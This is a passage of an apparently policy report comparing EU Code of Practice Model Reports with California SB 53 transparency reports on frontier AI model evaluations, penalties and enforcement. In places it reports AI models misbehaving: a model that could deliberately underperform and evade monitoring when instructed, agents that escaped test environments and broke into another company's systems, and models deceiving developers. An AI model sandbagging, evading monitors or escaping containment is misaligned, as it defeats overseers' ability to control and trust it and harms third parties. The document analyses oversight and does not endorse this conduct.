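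The samples might add less than they seem to. If Astra refused 99% of the attacks, five random samples would have only a 5% chance of including one that succeeded. OpenAI would probably have to supply some successful attacks anyway, because the Code separately requires any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. The samples' coverage also depends on what counts as one evaluation. If OpenAI treated the three subject areas as a single test with equal numbers of prompts, there would be a 13% chance that none of the five samples concerned biology. Treating each area as a separate evaluation, with its own samples, would prevent this.

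For Sacramento, OpenAI could cut almost all of this. Its summary of the assessments would mention that it had tested resistance to jailbreaks, if it did so under its framework, and its summary of results would add that Astra refused most attacks. The item on third parties would cover outside testers, whom OpenAI used for other jailbreak tests but doesn't mention for this one. Under "other steps", OpenAI might list the training that made Astra harder to jailbreak. It could delete the confidence intervals, the source of the prompts, the comparison with earlier models and the fact that the filters were off. A single sentence might then cover the whole test:

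> Automated testing found that the model refused most attempts to obtain help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

That sentence would be true whether Astra refused 90% of attacks or 99.9%. Someone who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about 100 times at the first rate and about once at the second.

### Different risks under similar names

OpenAI might even be able to leave the cyber prompts out of its California summary. SB 53 defines the cyber risk as an attack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The jailbreak test measures whether a person can get help from the model, and that person would normally direct the attack. The Code covers this case because its definition of cyber offence includes making sophisticated attacks easier for malicious people. OpenAI's finding that Astra can discover and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step" fits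 California's definition better, although a person could still oversee such an attack.

The Code and SB 53 differ less on biological risk. Both cover help with weapons, but the Code also covers accidents. If a model gave a well-meaning laboratory bad advice that led to an outbreak, the Code's definition of biological risk would cover it. SB 53's would not, because it concerns expert-level help with a weapon.

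California also sets a minimum size for each incident, while the Code requires a significant impact without giving a figure. If criminals used a model to run 10,000 separate ransomware attacks that each caused $200,000 of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would reach California's $1 billion threshold. The Code's definition of cyber offence, by contrast, mentions the scaling of attacks.

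Signatories must also consider risks beyond the Code's four named ones. These are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the Code's examples include public mental health, discrimination and concentration of power. The Astra card contains tests of how the model responds to users under 18 on self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. If OpenAI identified harm to mental health as a systemic risk, those results would belong in the Model Report. If it did not, the report would still have to explain how OpenAI identified risks, so the AI Office could ask why this one was missing. SB 53 requires neither the results nor the explanation.

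### Harmful manipulation

Manipulation is the largest difference, because the Code names it as one of its four risks and SB 53 leaves it out. Samwald and colleagues define it as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Signatories must set measurable capability tiers for each of the four named risks, and can use other criteria only for risks the Code doesn't name. A rule against political manipulation in a company's terms of use is therefore not enough to meet this requirement.

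OpenAI once had such tiers. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it rated models for persuasion on a scale from low to critical, and in 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address the problem through its usage policies and its specification for model behavior. The Future of Life Institute later listed no manipulation test for GPT-5.5.

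In September 2025, by contrast, Google added to its framework a critical level for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It then tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with human participants, as described in the previous section, and placed the model below that level.

SB 53 does not require OpenAI or Google to publish anything about manipulation, so OpenAI could drop the subject from its framework and Google could leave its study out of a transparency report. Both companies have signed the Code, which commits them to assess the risk and report the results to the AI Office. Google's Model Report would mostly add detail to a study the public already knows about, while OpenAI's could contain results with no public equivalent. OpenAI may, however, have restored some coverage of manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework of May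 2026.

Anthropic publishes results on manipulation without defining an unacceptable level. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes an evaluation of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. A version with reduced safety training did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic lists this evaluation under agent safety, separately from those it ties to its safety thresholds. The results rank the three models but don't establish whether any of them is dangerous. In a Model Report, Anthropic would have to place the result in a tier and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

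### Models inside the company

Signatories must describe in the Model Report how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the report is due only when the model goes on the market. If a company starts using a model for its own research in January and releases it in July, OES would normally receive a summary of any assessment of the risks from that internal use by about April. The AI Office would receive the Model Report in July.

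The Code also covers the months before release. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's development and stop using it if those risks are unacceptable. Their frameworks must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. The AI Office can see these estimates and can read about planned models in the reports on earlier ones, but it doesn't get test results for a model still inside the company unless it asks.

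Companies publish some of the most useful information on internal use voluntarily. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for Astra inside the company because of the model's cyber capabilities, and OpenAI describes these safeguards in the card. It encrypted the stored copies of the model, monitored every use of the model with tools, and alerted staff who could stop the work. Before wider internal use, Astra had to pass alignment tests and complete a period of restricted deployment. OpenAI had tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents broke into another AI company's systems during a cyber evaluation. The harm occurred during testing, when neither a Model Report nor a transparency report is due.

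Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is separate from any system card and deals with internal use. It covers the company's review before internal deployment, its monitoring of staff use and its treatment of unreleased models. One of its central claims is that misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in particular contexts is less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through internal use.

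If Anthropic is right, a report triggered by release comes late for this risk, and California's quarterly schedule suits it better. Release makes more sense as the trigger for reporting on misuse, because a would-be bioterrorist outside the company can't access the model until then.

### Timing and updates

California is stricter than the EU about when results are due. A large frontier developer must publish its summary by the time it deploys the model. A signatory can send its Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must then submit an interim report without delay, with its reasons for release and any changes that affect AI risks more widely. This report doesn't have to include the evaluation results. For up to three weeks, the AI Office could therefore have the developer's reasons for release without most of the evidence, while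 anyone could read a short summary of some of that evidence in the developer's California transparency report.

The EU requires much more after release than SB 53 does. Suppose that two months after launch, researchers find a prompting method that doubles a model's score on a biological test. The signatory would have to update its Model Report within a reasonable time if the discovery materially undermined the case for release, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. SB 53 would not require a new transparency report, because the developer hadn't modified the model.

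If the developer itself makes a change that undermines its case for release, such as adding more powerful tools, it must reassess the risks and finish updating the report before customers get the change. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, if a more capable model is due for release in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

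The EU and California could treat a change to Claude Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards differently. Anthropic has set the safeguards to block more than usual while it works on reducing false alarms, which it calls a "wider safety margin against jailbreaks". Before relaxing them, Anthropic may have to update its EU Model Report if its case for release depended on the stricter setting. In California, it would need a new transparency report only if its own framework treated the change as a substantial modification.

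Developers also correct their cards voluntarily. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and had recorded six changes to it by the end of the month. It corrected scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation. It also added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

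Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within two days, adding that CAIS, an outside organisation, had contributed to one of the biological evaluations. The extent of third-party involvement is one of the few facts about evaluations that SB 53 requires at launch. Whether the law required this disclosure depends on whether CAIS acted as an evaluator or only supplied material for the test.

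### New facts, more detail and legal force

A reporting duty can make a company disclose facts that nobody outside it knew, add detail to published facts, or report what it now reports by choice. The EU Model Report duty does all three, and the Californian duty mostly does the third.

Most of the new facts are the ones missing from the right-hand column of the table. The safety margin is probably the most valuable, because it shows how wrong the developer could be before its case for release failed. The conditions under which that case would stop holding are nearly as valuable. SB 53 could also bring out new facts, but mainly from companies that publish little. If it applies to a developer whose card omits dangerous capabilities, even a paragraph on the results would be an improvement. OES gets new facts from every large frontier developer that assesses its internal use and doesn't publish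 the findings.

SB 53 and the EU Model Report both ask about external testing, but the Model Report requires more detail. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the organisations that tested the model before release. In the system card, Anthropic adds that external testing supported its conclusion that the model was far from being able to replace its research staff. These facts might be enough for SB 53's item on third parties. A Model Report would also have to show how much access the evaluators had, which helps readers judge how much weight to give their agreement. That detail could matter more than some of the information on topics SB 53 doesn't cover.

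A legal duty to report matters most for findings a developer would rather not publish. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. Measure 7.5 requires signatories to report such findings. OpenAI had already published this one, so the AI Office would learn little new, but the duty would matter if another signatory found the same problem and preferred not to disclose it. SB 53 has no equivalent item, though a developer might have to include the finding in a summary if its framework relied on monitoring to control a catastrophic risk.

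### Duplication and different readers

Some repetition across these documents is useless. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 under both its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote to meet SB 53. Under both, it concluded that the model could help to make known biological weapons but did not meet the threshold for novel ones. The system card already reports this, so a separate Californian summary would give the public no new information. Copying the card's account into a Model Report would be just as redundant, since the AI Office can read the card.

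Other repetition is useful because readers need different things from the same result. A business customer may want to know how often a model refuses harmless requests, while a regulator needs to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Their needs differ most clearly when a developer argues that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no worrying new alignment properties. This comparison is a helpful shortcut for most readers, and Anthropic could use almost the same words in a Californian summary.

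The AI Office would need more than this comparison to justify a lighter assessment. The Code requires the developer to make the case separately for each risk, with benchmark scores essentially no higher than the older model's. A claim about the model overall isn't enough, because a model can be weaker on average and still be better at hacking.

Claude Opus 5.5 would have trouble meeting this test for cyber risk, because Anthropic found that it matched or exceeded both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the system card. In biology it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, so it might meet the test there.

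Even then, Anthropic would have to compare safeguards as well as scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards, with Fable 5.1 as the version for general use. The Code requires the developer to compare single versions. If Anthropic chose Mythos 5.1 as its reference, it would need to consider who could use each model and what each model's safeguards would block, even if their scores were identical.

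## Who can read each report, and what happens if it is false or missing?

The AI Office gets the detailed account of a developer's evaluations and must keep it confidential, while anyone can read California's much shorter account. A false or missing report could lead to a fine under either system. By December 2026 neither system appears to have led to a fine, although California's Attorney General had sued OpenAI under older laws over its safety claims.

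### Readers of the Model Report

Signatories give the AI Office the whole Model Report and can black out passages only where national security law requires it. For example, a developer that tested its model on classified nuclear questions might have to withhold those questions. Commercial secrecy is not a valid reason, because the Office has to protect what it receives. The Code's recitals (Samwald et al.) place information sent to the Office under Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires officials to respect trade secrets, ask only for data they strictly need, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

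A journalist could request a Model Report under the EU's general rules on access to documents, but the request would probably fail. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests and no overriding public interest favours disclosure.

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and can omit sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. Signatories don't need to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier model.

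A public summary can be necessary even though the AI Office can assess the risk from the full report, because regulators aren't the only people who reduce risk. If a model can find unknown flaws in common software, for example, hospitals and banks need to know so that they can prepare. The case for a public summary is therefore strongest when the findings are most worrying, which is also when a developer has most reason to avoid publishing one.

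### Redactions in California

Under section 22757.12(f) of the California Business and Professions Code, a developer can redact its public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

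Developers will rarely need to redact anything, because SB 53 requires only summaries. A developer that reports that its model solved "[redacted]" of a set of hacking exercises must justify the redaction and keep the score for five years. Neither requirement applies if it writes only that the model scored below the developer's threshold.

SB 53 lets developers choose the level of detail and remove their secrets, which may also protect the law in court. xAI has challenged a different California law, which requires companies to disclose their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". That argument would be much weaker against SB 53.

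### False statements in a system card

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. Large frontier developers also must not mislead about whether they are following their safety framework. Both bans cover statements in the transparency report and elsewhere, including system cards, blog posts and speeches by executives.

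A statement can be misleading even if its numbers are correct. Suppose a model solves 10% of hacking exercises on its first attempt and 65% within ten attempts. If the system card reported only the 10% and concluded that the model could not carry out a serious attack by itself, the Attorney General could argue that the card was misleading. A similarly selective account of a manipulation test would probably fall outside SB 53.

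The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith, provided they were reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer's code interpreter crashed in a tenth of its test runs and careful engineers missed the fault, this defence would probably succeed. If nobody had looked at the logs, a court could find that relying on the resulting score was unreasonable, even if the developer was honest.

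SB 53's penalty is up to $1 million per violation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the penalty applies only to large frontier developers, and that the Attorney General can sue for it but private individuals can't sue over such breaches. A smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break SB 53 without facing this penalty, but it could still face a case under a more general law. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues write in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that California's False Advertising Law may apply to what developers publish about their frameworks.

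A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The total penalty could be higher if a court counted several violations, for example if the company repeated a false score in a card, a blog post and a letter to customers. The cost of an investigation and damage to the company's reputation would probably matter more.

The ban might also discourage detail, because a 200-page card contains hundreds of claims that could turn out to be wrong, compared with a handful in a minimal report. The good-faith defence reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

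### Powers and fines in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a provider, evaluate its model, and order it to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. For an evaluation, the Commission can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

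The Commission can fine a provider only if it shows that the provider intentionally or negligently breached the AI Act, for example by failing to assess systemic risks under Article 55 or by refusing a formal request. Breaking the voluntary Code is not enough by itself. A signatory that never submitted a Model Report would lose its easiest way of showing compliance, but it could still argue that it had met its duties by other means.

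It is also unclear whether the Act allows fines for a false Model Report. It allows them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but it says so in the same clause that covers formal requests for information. A company could argue that the clause doesn't cover a report it submitted without such a request. The AI Office could avoid this dispute by formally requesting the data behind any important claim, because the clause clearly covers a misleading answer to such a request.

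At least once every 12 months after placing a model on the market, signatories of the Code must also assess whether they have followed their framework and list every departure from it, with the reasons. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the framework but no such list. An investigator who obtained a signatory's assessment could start from the company's own account of its departures.

The Commission sent its first formal requests to companies in late August 2026 and appears to have announced no fines by December. The absence of fines doesn't show that the Model Reports were accurate. Outsiders can't compare the companies' answers with their reports because both are confidential.

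### The Midas Project's allegations

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated the model as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI read the framework as requiring them only if the model could also work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

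This dispute depends on how to read a sentence that OpenAI wrote. The good-faith defence might protect OpenAI's public statements about its compliance. If The Midas Project's reading is correct, the defence would not excuse a failure to apply the safeguards, because it covers only statements.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a broader accusation the group made in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It did publish assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, but The Midas Project says that framework doesn't assess loss of control.

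OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This answer is fairly convincing for cyber offence and weapons, which the system cards cover in detail, but weaker for loss of control, which SB 53 lists as a catastrophic risk. If OpenAI assigned a tier for that risk and didn't publish it, the card may lack a required result. If it never assigned one, it may have broken its own framework. OpenAI could reply that the alignment tests in the Astra card cover the same danger, but readers would still not know which tier applied.

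The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted one violation for each release, or $12 million if it counted one for each missing tier. A court is less likely to accept the second count in full, because SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation. No public action by the Attorney General on either accusation was known by December 2026.

The Midas Project made its case by comparing OpenAI's public documents with each other, which was possible only because OpenAI had made specific promises.

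### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, when in fact it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

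That last allegation resembles a breach of SB 53, but the state's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful as well as fraudulent practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the unfair competition claim. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is 400 times as large, but the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

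Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. As IBTimes UK cautions, the larger figure comes from the company and doesn't represent 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many of the incidents may have been minor.

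SB 53 would not necessarily have made OpenAI publish the rest. Under the law, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, though Kumayama and colleagues note that some cases of a model deceiving its developer must also be reported. Developers report these incidents to OES, which publishes only anonymized yearly summaries.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, claiming that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI disputes the state's broader account. Its spokesperson said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, and was apparently being singled out for a challenge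 every major lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

### Who could catch a false claim?

The answer depends on what is wrong with the claim. The table sets out what each group could realistically do.

| Problem | AI Office | External evaluators | Staff | Outside readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reported the wrong score | Request the logs or rerun the test | Compare it with their own results | Check the logs | Notice a large error if the test is public |
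| The testers elicited too little | Examine the method and test the model | Try harder, if they have enough time and access | Know what the testers left out | Criticise the method if the card describes it |
| The developer left out a bad result | Request the evaluation records | Recognise the omission of their own findings | Know that the result exists | Learn of it only from a leak or investigation |
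| The developer broke a promise in its framework | Compare the framework with the Model Report | Notice if it concerns their own work | Know what the company did | Compare public documents |

The AI Office has the strongest legal tools. Five random transcripts from each evaluation won't reveal most rare faults, but the Office can also test the model. For example, it could obtain the prompts behind a reported refusal rate and run them again. It still needs enough skilled people to decide which of a report's many claims to check this way.

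California's Attorney General has no equivalent right under SB 53 to test a model, so he depends on documents and witnesses. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Hirst and Hossain) reports that his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The state may go further. On 18 November 2026, it recommended safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). In February, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported Senator Wiener's prediction that third-party audits could return under the next governor.

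External evaluators can find faults that no document would reveal. According to Johnson, METR, which tests models for several leading developers, told Congress that many of these companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. But evaluators usually depend on the developer for access, and their contracts may limit what they can publish. They also have a reason to soften their criticism if they want to test the developer's next model.

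Staff are often the only people who know that an unfavourable result exists. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing risk if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Once an employee presents evidence of retaliation, the burden of proof shifts to the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whistleblowers monthly updates. But late amendments narrowed the group the law protects (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). An engineer who maintained the testing software and spotted a false score might not be protected. In Europe, the Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of the AI Act, though it is unclear how much it would help an employee in San Francisco.

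Outside readers can sometimes test a claim by experiment. If a card reports that a model refuses 99% of attacks, about three of 300 similar attacks should succeed. If the claim were true, nine or more would succeed less than 1% of the time, so that result would cast doubt on it. But the developer could reply that the outsiders used harder prompts or a different version of the model. Outsiders also can't check how dangerous the model is without its safeguards, because the developer doesn't release that version.

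### Confidential detail or public scrutiny?

The best argument for confidentiality is that some evidence is dangerous to publish. A transcript of a model giving useful help with a biological weapon would help an attacker as well as a regulator. Published test questions may also end up in the next model's training data. Developers may be more willing to discuss weaknesses, such as a narrow safety margin or a flaw in their security, if their competitors won't see the report.

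The OpenAI case gives this last argument mixed support. If the complaint is accurate, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. But OpenAI also withheld details from them, so confidentiality alone didn't make it candid. A company under investigation has more reason to be guarded than one sending a routine report, so Model Reports may be franker than OpenAI was with investigators.

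Public reports allow more people to look for mistakes, including academics, journalists and competitors who know how the tests work. They also help the public check the regulator. If the AI Office received a Model Report with a weak case for release and did nothing, the public would have no way of knowing. Prosecutors can also use public documents in later investigations, by comparing what a company told its customers with its own records.

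Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety testing before they allow its release. Most of those governments will never see an EU Model Report, so they will depend on what developers publish.

These arguments are compatible with keeping some details confidential and publishing others. Jailbreak prompts, dangerous answers and security plans are good candidates for confidentiality. There is little reason to withhold the number of attempts, the tools the model had, how the developer counted refusals or how long outside testers had access, because readers need these details to interpret a score and none of them would help anyone build a weapon.

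## Can one document satisfy all three?

A developer could publish a system card and send the AI Office a confidential annex. The card would serve as California's transparency report, and the card and annex together would form the Model Report. The rules in both places seem to allow this. They also allow a single document, but California would require the developer to publish it and the EU would require it to include security plans and transcripts of dangerous answers.

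### What the rules allow

Commitment 7 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lets a signatory's Model Report refer to another report or notification if that document has already given the AI Office the relevant information. It also lets the signatory deliver the Model Report through a public link. The Code expressly accepts hyperlinks for the model specification and for outside evaluators' reports.

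The rule on references covers information that the developer has provided to the AI Office, so a card that is only on the company's website may not count. A careful developer would submit a dated copy of the card with the annex, and the annex should cite that copy instead of linking to the live card. Developers edit their cards after release, as OpenAI did six times in GPT-6 Astra's first month. Each edit to a linked card also changes the Model Report, and the Code requires an updated report to carry a version number, a date and a changelog.

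The clause in California's SB 53 that accepts system cards covers any "larger document", so a public Model Report would qualify once it also included basic facts such as the supported languages and a way to contact the developer. The report would have to be ready at deployment, because SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's 15-day extension.

A developer could also write one full Model Report and publish it with passages blacked out, so that the public could see where information was missing. The redaction rules in the California Business and Professions Code discourage this, because a developer must justify each redaction in a document it publishes to comply with SB 53. If it moves the same passages to an annex instead, it doesn't have to justify leaving them out, as long as California didn't require them.

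### What the annex must hold

The table assumes a detailed card like those from OpenAI and Anthropic. The annex for a shorter card would have to hold more.

| Content of the annex | Measure | Reason to keep it out of the card |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, training method and data, as far as the card omits them | 7.1(1) | Trade secrets |
| The company's own use of the model, including to build or oversee other models | 7.1(2) | Commercial plans |
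| Unpublished system prompts | 7.1(4) | May help attackers or competitors |
| Safety margin, conditions that would undermine the case for release, and how the company decided | 7.2 | Little, beyond embarrassment |
| Risk models and estimates, and assumptions about how customers will use the model | 7.3(1)(b)–(d) | Some scenarios could guide an attacker |
| Relevant results and methods missing from the card | 7.3(1)(e) | Depends on the test |
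| At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | 7.3(1)(f) | Dangerous answers and reusable test questions |
| Testers' access and resources | 7.3(1)(g) | Little |
| Defences against theft, and reasons for departing from those the Code lists | 7.3(3) | Would help thieves |
| Development plans for the next six months | 7.3(4) | Would help competitors |
| Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers | 7.4 | The outsiders control publication |
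| Discoveries that could change AI risks more widely, such as cheaper ways to train a model across distant data centres | 7.5 | Trade secrets, and possible misuse |

This annex could easily be longer than the card. A developer with ten relevant evaluations must provide at least 50 samples, and if the average transcript filled 20 pages, the samples alone would fill 1,000 pages.

Other parts would hardly change between models. A company that protects all its models in the same way could describe its security once and refer back to that description. But if the report on a third model referred to the report on the second, which referred to the first, officials would have to work out which statements still applied, as readers of Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro already do.

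The card and annex still wouldn't replace the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send to OES. A developer could reuse the annex's passage on internal use in those summaries, but the summaries are normally due every quarter, even when the developer releases nothing.

The card and the annex also have to agree. Suppose the card calls a model's safeguards highly effective, but the annex reports that outside testers bypassed them in two days. The annex's confidentiality would not protect the company from a claim in California that the card was misleading, and the Attorney General could probably demand the company's copy of the annex.

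### What developers have done

Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which developers pair a public card with an annex. But they can see how developers have handled the earlier step of writing a safety framework, which both the Code and SB 53 require.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The company said the framework would serve "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in 2023, would remain voluntary. The latter describes what Anthropic believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

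This separation limits Anthropic's legal exposure. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published frontier AI framework. If that framework is only the Compliance Framework, Anthropic could abandon a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy without breaching this duty. The law would still bar it from misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

It is less clear whether the Compliance Framework also serves as Anthropic's framework under the Code. Anthropic's announcement did not mention the Code or include harmful manipulation among the risks it listed, although signatories must set measurable tiers for that risk. Anthropic may have covered manipulation in a later version of the framework or in a separate document for the AI Office.

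OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 addresses both SB 53 and the Code and includes manipulation among its four risks. But OpenAI also kept its older Preparedness Framework and continued to organise its system cards around it, which led The Midas Project to complain that the cards omitted the tiers promised in the newer document. OpenAI could have avoided much of that dispute with a short table in each card giving the model's level under both frameworks.

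It is unclear whether Google, Meta and xAI each wrote one text or several. Google added manipulation to its existing framework, which suggests it prefers to extend one text. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter and very likely falls under SB 53, so it would benefit from using one framework for both. However, it has not publicly explained the revisions to its own framework. Meta has not signed the Code, so it can organise its evidence for the AI Office differently, though a card and annex modelled on Commitment 7 might be the easiest way to show compliance with Article 55.

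### METR's example framework

A developer that wants one framework for both the EU and California could start from a public template. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets out the commitments of an imaginary developer. An early version followed the third draft of the Code, and METR revised it in August 2025 to follow the final text. In November, METR added SB 53 as a secondary source and included a key showing which passages came from European rules, from SB 53 or from neither.

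Most of what SB 53 requires in a framework has a counterpart in the Code. The November additions included a section on the internal-use reports that SB 53 requires developers to send to OES. METR also cited SB 53's requirement that developers describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. A framework based on the Code could help a developer show California that it has done this.

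The template is more specific than SB 53 requires. In the August version, a model reaches the cyber risk tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. It reaches the AI research tier if it either completes realistic eight-hour projects half the time or makes researchers more than twice as fast. METR left the harmful manipulation tier as a placeholder for the developer to fill in, so the template was least useful for the largest difference between the two laws.

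Copying the example would not be enough to comply with the Code, which requires signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. METR wrote in November that it did not believe its example was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. The example also doesn't replace the reports themselves. Its imaginary developer promises a full model report, public summaries and separate reports on internal use.

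### Common reporting formats

In SB 53's findings, reproduced by AGORA, California's legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law does not standardise the reporting it requires.

The STREAM standard covers chemical and biological evaluations. A developer could use its questions in both a system card and an annex, but would need other questions for cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

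Evaluation Cards cover many more kinds of test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) bases the format on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff and a review of 52 papers. The format combines information about the test, the run and the model in one record, and traces each score through up to five levels, from a family of tests down to the scoring rule. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, can be traced to its accuracy on the advanced questions in one 500-question version, as reported by one outside organisation.

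The software behind the format collects results from existing sources, so developers don't have to fill in another form. It then shows whether each result is missing the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete its documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others.

Reuel and colleagues applied this to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the prompt template or the answer length limit. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

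Some of the gaps may be settings that developers published but the database never collected. Public benchmarks also make up much of the evidence, while developers keep many tests of dangerous capabilities private. Evaluation Cards could standardise the test results in a Model Report, but they don't cover the case for release, the security measures or the company's plans.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes voluntary guidance on safety evaluations. This guidance could gain some indirect legal weight, because the Code defines best practice by what providers accept as best, and SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Guidance that the leading companies have agreed on is good evidence of best practice in both senses. But it would be a weak basis for a common report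 if the companies agreed only on what they already wanted to disclose.

A harmonised European standard would carry more weight because following one creates a presumption of compliance with Article 55, but none appears to exist yet for evaluating models with systemic risk. The European Commission already has a simple form for recording general information about a model, the Model Documentation Form for the Code's Transparency chapter. A similar form for evaluations could have fields for attempts, tools, refusals and human baselines, with space for explanation.

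### Other states' laws

American states are moving towards a common framework more than a common evaluation report. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. They share four elements: a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. They do not share a requirement to publish detailed evaluation results.

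The schemes differ most on which risks and models they cover. They also differ on outside evaluation, as the table shows. The entries for bills give their status in June 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
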